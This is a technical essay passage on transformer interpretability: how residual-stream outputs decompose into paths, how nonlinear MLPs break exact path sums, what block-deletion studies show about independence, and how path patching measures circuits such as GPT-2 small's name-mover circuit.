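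Kamath and colleagues therefore broke down the attention scores as well, into contributions from pairs of features (directions in the stream that respond to a recognisable concept). In a selected group of heads, they removed a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the position of "Sally", but only when computing the attention scores. The heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it, but the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

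### Measuring the terms order by order

The order of a term is the number of heads its path passes through. Elhage and colleagues devised a way to measure how much all the terms of a given order contribute, without computing them one by one:

1. Run the model on a text and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns imposed. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss, which measures how poor the predictions are.
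3. Run it again with the same patterns. Add to the stream the outputs saved in step 2, and save the new outputs that the heads compute. The logits now contain the direct path and all the single-head terms. Record the loss.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the previous run. Every repetition lets in paths that are one head longer.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of that order. One can check the method on the two-number example, where no patterns need freezing. The first output is 1, from the direct path. The second is $1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5$, and the third adds the interaction to give 4.5.

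Elhage and colleagues found that the second-order terms had only a small marginal effect in the two-layer model they examined. They concluded that efforts to understand this model should focus on the direct path and the single-head terms, especially those for second-layer heads.

The imposed attention patterns come from the intact model, so they preserve everything that first-layer heads do to the second layer's queries and keys. The induction heads keep attending to the right positions during the test, and their dependence on the first layer counts towards the single-head terms. The result therefore isn't evidence that the heads work separately. Elhage and colleagues likewise write that it rules out an important role only for value composition. They later corrected a software bug that had affected a diagram of how strongly the heads connect. The corrected diagram showed more composition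 than the original, including two induction heads that drew on an additional first-layer head. The bug affected no other figure, so the result about second-order terms stands.

The result also combines the effects of all 144 virtual heads, so the total could be small even if some help and others do harm. It comes from a single small model. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which seems plausible given how quickly the number of virtual heads grows with model size.

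Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas ran a different test, on networks with six attention layers that they had trained on three small tasks. They sampled paths of a given length at random and added up only those paths' outputs. Paths through a single head reached an accuracy of more than 0.8 at memorising labels, 0.6 at sorting letters and 0.65 at finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas conclude that the transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths".

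This goes a little too far, because the test shows only that long paths are of little use by themselves. A long path could still supply a correction that is useful only when added to the output of the short ones, as the $MA$ term does when a task requires 4.5 and the other terms add up to 3.5. The procedure of Elhage and colleagues is better in this respect because it measures each order with all the lower orders in place.

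### Counting paths through twelve layers

A 12-layer transformer has 24 blocks, with one attention block and one MLP block in each layer. A path either passes through or skips each block, so there are $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ paths, ignoring the choice of head within each attention block. With real MLPs, these paths are routes through the wiring, and the output is not an exact sum over them.

Of these, $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ skip every MLP and 4,096 skip every attention block. The direct path is in both groups, so 8,191 paths skip at least one type of block. These are about 0.05% of the total, and the rest pass through both types.

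In some models, the attention block and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the update as

$$x + \text{Attn}(N_1(x)) + \text{MLP}(N_2(x))$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are normalisation steps. According to *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023), large models including PaLM and ViT-22B also use the parallel design. Both blocks read the same stream, so no path can go through attention and then the MLP of the same layer. The two-number example would give $1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5$, without the interaction. A path now has three options in each layer, which makes $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ paths. The same 8,191 paths avoid one type of block, but they are now about 1.5% of the total.

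| Design | Paths through 12 layers | Paths that avoid one type of block | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, then MLP | 16,777,216 | 8,191 | 0.05% |
| Attention and MLP in parallel | 531,441 | 8,191 | 1.5% |

It is tempting to conclude that 99.95% of what an ordinary transformer does is a mixture of attention and MLPs. But a count is not a weight. Let each of the 24 serial blocks be linear and multiply a one-number stream by the same factor $c$. A path through $k$ blocks then contributes $c^k$, and the paths that avoid one type of block make up this share of the output:

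$$\frac{2(1+c)^{12} - 1}{(1+c)^{24}}$$

If $c = 1$, every path counts equally and the share is 0.05%. If $c = 0.1$, it is 54%, and if $c = 0.01$, it is 99%, mostly from the direct path. The wiring and the number of paths are the same in all three cases. A smaller $c$ gives short paths more weight, and short paths are less likely to include both types of block. Of the 301 paths that pass through at most two blocks, 157 avoid one type.

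Evidence from real networks also suggests that most paths contribute little. The parallel design removes about 97% of the paths in a 12-layer model, yet *GPT-NeoX-20B* cites an earlier project in which parallel and serial models had comparable loss curves early in training. The parallel models were trained from scratch without those paths, so they may have learned other ways to do the same work, but they evidently didn't need the paths.

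Deleting one block from an image network with the same additive design halves the number of paths, as *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) points out, yet trained networks lose little performance when a block is deleted. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found that most of the gradient (the signal used to adjust the weights in training) in a 110-layer network comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. These findings don't measure how much mixed paths contribute in a language model, but they are good reasons not to infer that contribution from the number of paths.

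### Whether one can reason about each term independently

Elhage and colleagues write that each term in the one-layer expansion "can be reasoned about independently". This is true arithmetically, because once the attention patterns are fixed, one can compute each term without the others and add them up to get the logits. But arithmetic independence is not enough to make a term a functional pathway, and the terms depend on each other in at least three other ways.

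One way paths depend on each other is through the attention weights. Even in a one-layer model, the softmax normalizes across positions, so the weight on one token depends on all the other tokens the head can see, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. In deeper models, the weight also depends on other heads, through query and key composition. Freezing the attention patterns hides these dependences in the coefficients without removing them.

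Different terms also share weights. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, each head appears in 13 terms, one for the head alone and 12 that pair it with a head in the other layer. Changing a head's value or output matrix to alter one of these terms, whether through training or a researcher's edit, will generally alter the others.

Finally, a term's effect on the prediction depends on the other terms. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP and no normalisation. Its logits are exactly the sum of a direct part, an attention part and an MLP part, as long as the MLP part is kept whole. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The token that scores highest is "Mrs" in the direct part, "ely" in the attention part and "ATION" in the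 MLP part, but "E" has the highest total because it scores fairly high in all three.

The largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" is also misleading. It connects "IN" to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The other paths reliably outweigh it, so it has almost no effect on the output, and the little effect it has makes the predictions worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to the narrowness of the stream, which forces many connections to share the same few dimensions.

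Terms can even cancel. Turner and colleagues examined a feature in the same model's MLP that responds to line breaks in computer code. It receives strong input about a token's position in the text, both directly from the embedding and through attention, but as one input rises, the other falls by almost the same amount (slope −0.993), so their sum is roughly constant. The feature's response depends mainly on which token it is reading and on what attention brings in about the surrounding code. Someone who looked at only one of the positional inputs might conclude that the feature tracks position.

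## What nonlinear blocks do to the sum of paths

Every exact path sum so far either comes from a network that is linear once the attention patterns are frozen, or treats the MLP's output as a single term. Applying an ordinary MLP's nonlinear function to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results, so there may be no definite amount of the output that comes from each path.

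### An MLP output that belongs to no single path

Suppose again that the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. An attention block copies what it reads and adds it to the stream, which becomes 2. An MLP block then reads the stream's value $z$ and adds $\max(0, z - 1.5)$ to the stream. Here $z$ is 2, so the block adds 0.5 and the final value is 2.5.

The MLP's output can't be divided into a part from the embedding and a part from attention, as it could be if the blocks were linear. The MLP writes 0 if it reads only the embedding's 1 or only attention's 1, but it writes 0.5 if it reads both, so its whole output comes from the interaction between the two. Adding up the four paths separately would give $1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2$, which omits the MLP's 0.5.

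| Blocks switched on | Final value |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Attention only | 2 |
| MLP only | 1 |
| Both | 2.5 |

An exact sum still exists if we define its terms by switching blocks on and off. Let $v(T)$ be the output with only the blocks in the set $T$ switched on. The term for a set $S$ is whatever remains after subtracting the terms of all its smaller subsets, a calculation known as Möbius inversion:

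$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

In the example, the terms are 1 for neither block, 1 for attention, 0 for the MLP and $2.5 - 2 - 1 + 1 = 0.5$ for the pair. They add up to the full output of 2.5, as terms defined this way would for any function. Each term equals the contribution of one path if the network is linear, but in a nonlinear network the pair's term is only an interaction, and no signal of that size travels along a path through both blocks.

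The interaction can also be negative. If the MLP computed $\max(0, 1.5 - z)$ instead, it would write 0.5 without attention and nothing with it, and the pair's term would be −0.5.

### Three claims about the same network

It is easy to run together three claims about residual networks, and only one of them fails when blocks are nonlinear.

The final residual stream is exactly the sum of the embedding and every block's output, even if the blocks are nonlinear. The number of terms grows only linearly with depth (25 for a 12-layer transformer). In the example, the terms are 1, 1 and 0.5. The last term, the MLP's output, includes the effect of attention on the MLP's input.

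The unravelled view of Veit and colleagues substitutes each block's input into the formula for the next block. For three blocks $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ and an input $y_0$, this gives

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$$

This formula has $2^3 = 8$ routes from input to output when drawn as a tree, and each further block doubles the number. But the formula has only four terms. Four of the routes enter $f_3$ together as a sum, and $f_3$ produces one output from all of them. The tree correctly shows where data can flow and is useful for experiments that change the signal along one route, but its branches are not quantities that add up to the output.

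The claim that fails is that the output is a sum of $2^n$ terms, one for each path through $n$ blocks. This is exact for linear blocks. It is also exact for derivatives, as Chen and colleagues point out in their work on jet expansions, because the chain rule multiplies the blocks' derivatives together:

$$\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial y_0} = (I + D_n) \cdots (I + D_2)(I + D_1)$$

Here $D_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of block $i$ at the state it actually reads. In the example, attention has a slope of 1, and so does the MLP when its input is above 1.5. The product is $(1+1)(1+1) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$. A small increase in the embedding therefore increases the output by four times as much, and each path contributes a quarter of that increase.

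The path through the MLP alone therefore has a slope of 1, even though the MLP outputs nothing without attention. This is because the slope is measured in the intact model, where attention has already pushed the MLP past its threshold. A sum over gradient paths describes small changes near the intact model, so it can't be used to predict what the model would do without one of its blocks.

Even people who work on these models confuse the claims. An informal proposal for analysing transformer circuits expanded $(I + M)\circ(I + A)$ into $I + A + M + M \circ A$, where $\circ$ means applying one function to the result of another, and suggested that a circuit might be a sum of a few such terms. A reader pointed out that this step requires $M$ to be linear, and the author accepted that the mathematics was wrong. The reader also noted that the tree is still valid, since it does not imply that the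 output is a sum over all separate paths.

### Whether addition makes the stream linear

Some researchers take the exact sum of block outputs to mean that the residual stream is linear. Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what it is supposed to be linear in. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer $q$, which is a common way to steer a model. The state at a later layer $\ell$ becomes

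$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v + \sum_{k=q+1}^{\ell} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k)$$

where $\Delta a_k$ and $\Delta m_k$ are the changes in the outputs of later blocks, which now read a different vector. Nothing in the architecture makes these changes small or simple. Hewitt adds that even a network without skip connections is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others. If being such a sum made a transformer linear in any useful sense, every neural network would be linear.

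This seems right as far as guarantees go, but one part of the argument depends on where normalisation is applied. Hewitt denies that an MLP's output is even a linear combination of the columns of its second weight matrix, because the essay's formula normalises that output. In the design described at the start, normalisation acts only on the block's input, so the output is such a combination plus a constant.

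One can accept Hewitt's argument and still think that the skip connections matter. They carry $v$ to the end with weight 1, whatever later blocks do, while without them $v$ itself wouldn't survive the next layer. Everything else in the formula is a measurable change, so how well an additive treatment works for a given model, text and $v$ is an empirical question. Hewitt largely agrees. Hewitt accepts that additive interventions often work to some extent, suggests that residual connections may make suitable functions easier to learn, and asks researchers to defend their methods by results instead of by appeal to the architecture.

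There is also a precise account of when two contributions add. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two versions of a prompt. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the versions in one component's output, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything that bypasses the component. If the map from the stream to the model's output is smooth, the interaction between the two is

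$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar H$ is the average curvature of that map (its matrix of second derivatives) over the region between the versions. The interaction is zero if the map is affine there, meaning linear plus a constant. It is also zero if the map treats the two contributions separately, however nonlinear its treatment of each may be. So a nonlinear network can still have additive parts.

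Tracr compiles small programs into transformer weights without training, and gives each variable its own set of directions in the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and any pair of inputs.

One can score an attention head in a trained model by damaging it in a normal run or by restoring it in a corrupted run. The two scores differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. In GPT-2 small, they ranked heads almost identically (correlation 0.996) when the normal and corrupted prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 on a task that asks which of two people received something, where the prompts differed more. Additivity is evidently a good approximation for some comparisons and a very poor one for others, even within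 the same family of models.

### Splitting the output with derivatives

Several methods try to recover something like a path sum for nonlinear networks. All of them use derivatives, and each leaves something over.

Chen and colleagues use jets, which are essentially Taylor polynomials that one can handle as functions. Suppose a block $f$ reads $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ comes from the embedding and $x_2$ from attention. They approximate $f$ once around each part and take a weighted average:

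$$f(x_1 + x_2) = w_1\, J^k\! f(x_1) + w_2\, J^k\! f(x_2) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $J^k\! f(x_i)$ is the degree-$k$ Taylor polynomial of $f$ around $x_i$, evaluated at the full sum. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If $k = 0$, the polynomial is the constant $f(x_i)$. Repeating the procedure block by block gives a term for each of the $2^L$ paths through $L$ blocks, plus a remainder.

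In the worked example, $f$ is flat around both parts, since each part is 1 and the threshold is 1.5. Every polynomial is therefore zero, whatever its degree, and the remainder is the entire 0.5. (Jets require smooth functions, so the sharp corner exaggerates the problem, but a low-degree polynomial would also miss a smooth bend that lies well away from both parts.)

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder generally doesn't vanish as $k$ grows. They describe expansions as ways to rewrite a network's computation, not as approximations to it. In their experiments the remainder was sometimes small, and the expansion's logits sometimes pointed in nearly the same direction as the model's. An analyst can also shrink the remainder by choosing the expansion's weights for each input, but the amount assigned to a path then depends partly on that choice. The method seems most useful for questions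 about particular terms. For example, one can read from the model's weights which words tend to follow which along a short path, without running the model on any text.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, take a different approach. They multiply the output of each block $F_i$ by a number $\lambda$ and expand the result in powers of $\lambda$. For a stream that starts at $z$, their Residual Expansion Theorem gives

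$$z + \lambda \sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

The first-order terms run every block on the starting vector, which is not what later blocks read in practice. The second-order terms multiply an earlier block's output by a later block's derivative at the starting vector, rather than feeding that output through the later block, as $F_j(F_i(z))$ would. Higher-order terms involve higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn describe them as much harder to interpret.

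They present the theorem as a proof of the idea that a residual network is an ensemble of shallower ones. It supports that idea when $\lambda$ is small. Ordinary networks have $\lambda = 1$, and the terms left out may then be large. In the worked example, the output is

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda \max(0, \lambda - 0.5)$$

while the series gives $1 + \lambda$ at every order. The series is exact up to $\lambda = 0.5$ and misses 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$, because the MLP doesn't switch on until the attention output is large enough. The theorem is more convincing as an explanation of why deep residual networks are hard to train without normalisation. The number of terms of order $k$ grows roughly as the $k$-th power of the depth $n$, so the output can explode unless something scales the blocks down. Dherin and Munn found that $\lambda = 1/n$ made training stable without normalisation, and that values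 nearer $1/\sqrt{n}$ gave better accuracy.

### Measuring the direct, attention-only, MLP-only and joint parts

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, avoids a remainder by dividing only the derivative. Let $s_{AM}$ be the output's sensitivity to a small change in the stream when all later blocks respond to the change. Let $s_A$ be the sensitivity when only attention blocks respond, $s_M$ when only MLPs respond, and $s_0$ when neither does. The four parts are

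$$\text{direct} = s_0, \qquad \text{attention-only} = s_A - s_0, \qquad \text{MLP-only} = s_M - s_0$$

$$\text{joint} = s_{AM} - s_A - s_M + s_0$$

The joint part covers every path through at least one attention block and at least one MLP, in either order. The four parts always add up to the full derivative, but they describe only small changes around the intact model. In the worked example, each part is 1.

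Shu applied this to two language models on prompts that assign attributes to two named people and ask about one of them. Shu made the change about halfway through each network, along a direction that carries information about whether the two attributes match. Shu also tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using directions estimated from edits to the backgrounds of bird photographs.

If $t_1, \dots, t_4$ are the contributions of the four parts to the answer, their degree of cancellation is

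$$R = \frac{(t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4)^2}{t_1^2 + t_2^2 + t_3^2 + t_4^2}$$

$R$ is 4 if the parts are equal and have the same sign, 1 if reinforcement and cancellation balance, and 0 if the parts cancel completely. It equals 1 plus a cross-term for each pair of parts. A cross-term is negative when its two parts have opposite signs. The table gives the averages of $R$ and of three of the six cross-terms.

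| Model | $R$ | Attention-only and joint | Direct and MLP-only | Attention-only and MLP-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.662 | −0.262 | −0.213 | −0.023 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.614 | −0.332 | −0.108 | −0.006 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.284 | −0.157 | −0.061 | −0.020 |

The joint part opposes the attention-only part in all three models, and quite strongly in the language models. In the vision transformer, the four parts are also of comparable size. An analysis that left out the mixed paths would therefore often get the size of the effect substantially wrong, and possibly its sign.

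The cross-terms in the last column show only whether two contributions have the same sign, not whether one block affects another. Their average can also be near zero because positive and negative values cancel across prompts. The column is therefore not evidence that attention and MLPs work separately. Any dependence between them is in the joint part by definition.

The cancellation is also not specific to the information that Shu studied. Random directions gave nearly the same $R$: 0.681 in Qwen, 0.684 in Llama and 0.277 in the vision transformer. The cancellation also depends on how one groups the paths. When Shu divided the same total in the vision transformer by depth instead of by block type, $R$ rose from 0.284 to 0.409.

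In the language models, splitting the last MLP into two groups of units showed that parts of that MLP oppose each other. With the split, the extra cancellation for meaningful directions over random ones grew from about 0.03 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.05 to 0.17 in Llama. "MLP-only" is therefore a valid category for sorting contributions, but the contributions in it don't act as a single component.

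### What deleting blocks shows about independence

Even if the output is not a sum over paths, the paths might be nearly independent in practice. Veit and colleagues argued for this in 2016 by deleting parts of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. In a network with 54 residual blocks, deleting one block rarely changed the error noticeably, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer from VGG, an older kind of network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

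Veit and colleagues then deleted several blocks at random and, in a separate experiment, swapped pairs of blocks. The error rose smoothly as they deleted or swapped more blocks. The error of an ensemble of separate models also rises smoothly as models are removed, and they concluded that the paths "do not strongly depend on each other".

The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, but the increase was large. It went from about 6% for an intact network to around 20% after ten deletions, and was much higher after twenty.

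They also showed that training doesn't need the long paths. The short paths that carry most of the gradient made up only 0.45% of all paths. When they trained a network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active at each step, which left mainly short paths, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training. This is good evidence about which paths training requires, but not evidence that the paths in the finished network work independently, because short paths can share blocks and enter the same nonlinear function together.

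A rival explanation of the deletions doesn't require independent paths. According to *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), successive blocks refine one shared estimate. Deleting a block then gives the next block a slightly worse estimate of the same kind, which it can still improve. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) found that some blocks form new representations, while higher blocks mostly refine existing ones. Under this explanation, each block depends on the result of the earlier blocks, but not much on any particular one.

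Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, measured the interactions directly. They took two trained image networks, ResNet-18 (8 residual blocks) and ResNet-34 (16 blocks), and ran them with every possible combination of blocks switched on, 256 for the smaller network and 65,536 for the larger. They first found that the outputs of these partial networks don't behave like separate contributions. Adding up the outputs for ResNet-18 gave logits about 79 times too large, and the highest-scoring class matched the full network's for only 0.6% of images.

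Yan and colleagues then used Möbius inversion, which is exact, to find how many blocks take part in the largest terms. The squared size of the terms peaked at sets of 5 blocks in ResNet-18 and 10 in ResNet-34. Sets of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14% of the total in ResNet-18. They conclude that these networks work mainly through interactions among many blocks.

The result rules out an additive account of these networks, but the peaks are less informative than they look. A term for $k$ blocks adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs. If the network's 256 outputs were independent random numbers, the expected squared size of each term would be proportional to $2^k$, and the total for all sets of $k$ blocks would be proportional to $\binom{8}{k}2^k$. This total peaks at 5 and 6 blocks, with an average of 5.3 blocks, compared with a measured average of about 5.0. For a 16-block network,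 the random average is 10.7 and the measured average was 9.9.

So the peaks don't show that ResNet-18 computes with groups of five. They may mostly reflect how erratically a network behaves when many of its blocks are missing. Yan and colleagues do find that images of the same class share more of their largest interaction terms than images of different classes, although most of these terms are common to all images.

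### How mild damage and strong interactions fit together

Suppose two blocks do the same job, so the output is 0 with neither block and 1 with either or both. Measured from the network with neither block, each block contributes 1 and their interaction is −1. Deleting both blocks from the intact network reduces the output to 0, but deleting only one changes nothing, because the interaction is as large in magnitude as each block's contribution and cancels it. Mild damage after a deletion can therefore indicate redundancy rather than independence.

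Veit and colleagues started from an intact network and removed a modest share of its blocks, whereas Yan and colleagues defined their terms relative to a network with every residual block switched off and treated all combinations of blocks equally. The effect of deleting one block from the intact network is the sum of all the interactions that include it, and these interactions can be large and still nearly cancel.

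The measurements differ as well. Veit and colleagues counted wrong answers, so a change in the logits affected their results only if it changed the top class. Yan and colleagues measured the logits themselves. Their networks also had far fewer blocks, so each block probably mattered more.

Yan and colleagues also tested the regime in which the Residual Expansion Theorem works best, by shrinking every block's output by a factor $\lambda$. They prove that, for smooth blocks, an interaction among $k$ blocks shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^k$. In ResNet-18, the average order did fall from 5.0 to 1.1 as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0.1. But making the interactions small in this way also turned the trained network into a different one, whose predictions matched the original's on 93.8% of images at $\lambda = 0.95$, 73.1% at 0.8 and 5.2% at 0.5.

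### What carries over to transformers

Transformers also tolerate the loss of a layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-layer deletions in a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in eight models. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without further training.

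These experiments remove or move whole layers, so we can't use them to determine whether attention and MLPs depend on each other. Swapping neighbours is also a much smaller change than shuffling blocks across an entire network. Lad and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of four stages of processing, from combining nearby tokens to sharpening the final prediction. If they are right, the order of layers matters more between stages than within them.

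A layer can have a small effect on the final prediction but a larger effect inside the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and measured the changes in later computation and in the output. Skipping layers in the second half changed both much less than skipping layers in the first half. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern in most of the protein language models it examines, which read sequences of amino acids instead of words. Near-independence may therefore describe many late layers fairly well, but it is a poor description of layers whose results the rest of the network uses.

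The interaction orders measured in ResNets don't carry over to transformers. In an ordinary transformer, block outputs simply add up in the stream, but ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 apply a nonlinear function to the stream after each addition, so the plain sum doesn't hold for them. Transformers also have their own sources of interaction in attention patterns and normalisation. Repeating the full measurement on the 24 blocks of a 12-layer transformer would take about 16.8 million runs for each text.

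Smaller measurements do show interactions in transformers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the task of identifying who received something, replacing the outputs of attention heads with outputs from a different prompt. Replacing all 144 heads did less damage than replacing only the 26 that earlier work had identified as the circuit for the task. The other 118 heads must therefore either behave differently when those 26 are replaced or affect the output differently.

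*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that if removing some components changes the effect of removing another, the change exactly equals the sum of all interactions that include the other component and at least one of those already removed. This holds for any transformer, but it doesn't limit how large the sum can be.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gets closer to a limit for the simplest case, an attention head and the MLP of the same layer. Let $g$ be the MLP together with its normalisation, $r$ the stream it reads and $\eta$ the part of $r$ that disappears when one ablates the head. The MLP's output changes by

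$$g(r - \eta) - g(r) = -g'(r)\,\eta + \text{an error of order } \|\eta\|^2$$

provided that $g$ has bounded curvature. The worked example has a sharp corner and so no such bound. There the derivative predicts a change of −1, while the true change is −0.5. With smooth functions the estimate is reliable for small $\eta$, but ablating a head that matters is rarely a small change.

For components in different layers, the case that matters most for long paths, Khemais derives an exact formula whose remainder can be any size. Khemais tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five prompts, looking for components that carry out the same kind of task, and found a measurable interaction on three, each time between components in different layers.

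## Measuring the effect of a single path

A researcher can measure the effect of one path through a nonlinear network by changing the signal that travels along it, keeping the signals on all the other paths as they were, and seeing how the output changes. This works even if the path has no definite share of the output, because it doesn't require expanding the output into a sum. A "pathway" could then mean a causal path, one where changing the signal alters a particular behaviour.

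### How path patching works

The patching experiments described so far copy a component's output from one run into another, and the copied output then reaches every later component. Path patching limits where it goes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method for attention heads. It needs an original text, a comparison text, a sender (the head whose signal changes) and a receiver (such as the query of a later head, or the final state of the stream). There are four runs:

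1. Run the model on the comparison text and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original text and save the same outputs.
3. Run it on the original text again, with the sender's output from run 1 and every other head frozen at its output from run 2. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation steps. Save the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run it on the original text once more, impose the saved value on the receiver, and recompute everything after it. The change in the output is the effect of the path.

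Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route that passes through them, but not routes through MLPs. So a "direct" path from one head to another in this method includes several routes, some of which pass through MLPs.

The measured effect of a path depends on what is frozen. In the small nonlinear network from before, the stream starts at 1, attention copies what it reads, and the MLP adds $\max(0, z-1.5)$, for a final value of 2.5. With a comparison input of 0, attention writes 0 instead of 1. Replacing attention's 1 with this 0 lowers the final value by 1 if the MLP stays frozen at 0.5, and by 1.5 if the MLP is free to respond. Both numbers are correct, but the second also includes attention's effect through the MLP.

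### A separate copy of the input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They turn the network into a tree by copying each component once for every route that uses its output, until each path starts from its own copy of the input. For one attention block $A$ and one MLP $M$, this gives

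$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + A(x_1) + M\big(x_2 + A(x_3)\big)$$

If all four copies are equal, the tree computes exactly what the network does. To test one path, we set its copy to the comparison input and leave the others unchanged. As before, the branches of the tree are not quantities that add up to the output.

In the small network, changing copies from 1 to 0 has these effects:

| Path changed | Output | Effect |
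|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | |
| Direct ($x_0$) | 1.5 | −1 |
| Attention only ($x_1$) | 1.5 | −1 |
| MLP only ($x_2$) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Attention, then MLP ($x_3$) | 2 | −0.5 |
| All four | 0 | −2.5 |

The four separate effects add up to −3, not −2.5, because the MLP's 0.5 disappears if either of its inputs does. Changing the copies one after another and recording the effect of each step makes the effects add up. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), a statistics paper, defines the effects of four paths this way. But the path through both blocks then has an effect of −0.5 if it changes first and 0 if it changes last.

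The idea comes from the study of causation. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) set out a definition that Pearl had given earlier. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the cause is treated as having a new value along the chosen paths and its old value along all the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their tree computes the same quantity for a network with no randomness.

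### Edges and paths

There are far too many paths to test one by one, so most studies test edges, which are direct connections from one component to a later one. The 24 blocks of a 12-layer transformer, together with its input and output, make 26 nodes. Each pair of nodes has one edge, which gives $26 \times 25 / 2 = 325$ edges, compared with more than 16 million paths. An edge between two consecutive blocks lies on $2^{22}$ paths, a quarter of the total. If changing the signal on an edge changes the output, at least one of those paths matters, but the test doesn't show which.

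A path can have no effect even when every edge on it matters. Suppose the input is a number $x = 1$ and attention block $A$ copies it. An MLP then writes two numbers in separate directions of the stream: $u = 2x$, computed from the embedding, and $v = 3A(x)$, computed from attention's output. The output reads $u$ directly but not $v$. A later attention block copies $v$ to where the output can read it, so the result is $2 + 3 = 5$. The path from the embedding through $A$ and the MLP directly to the output has no effect, but removing any one of its edges changes the result.

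Now let the comparison input be 0:

- Changing the edge from the MLP to the output removes $u$, and the result is 3.
- Changing the edge from $A$ to the MLP removes $v$, and the result is 2. Changing the edge from the input to $A$ does the same.
- Changing only the path from the input through $A$ and the MLP straight to the output leaves the result at 5. The only thing that changes on this path is $v$, which the output doesn't read there.

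A diagram made up of the edges that matter would include this path, and a reader could easily take it for a working one.

Researchers often estimate edge effects instead of measuring them. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes attribution patching, which uses a gradient instead of a separate run for each component, so it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The survey also describes a later version that scores edges. Like the derivative-based estimates described earlier, these scores are reliable only for small changes.

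### Circuits found by path patching

Wang and colleagues used their method on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The comparison sentences had three unrelated names. The score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and this difference averaged 3.56.

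"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three late heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it. Four earlier heads change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". These four depend on heads that detect the repeated name. A path expansion with frozen attention patterns leaves out this kind of influence on attention. Path patching picks it up because everything after the receiver is recomputed.

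The finished circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model kept 87% of its score. However, when they searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences in score as large as 3.09, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use.

The circuit consists only of attention heads, but the MLPs ran normally during the tracing and in the 87% test, so it isn't an attention-only pathway. Replacing the output of any one MLP after the first with an average did little harm, but doing this to all of them at once lowered the score to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Such a large change may disrupt the model in other ways too, but the result suggests that many important paths run through both attention and MLP blocks.

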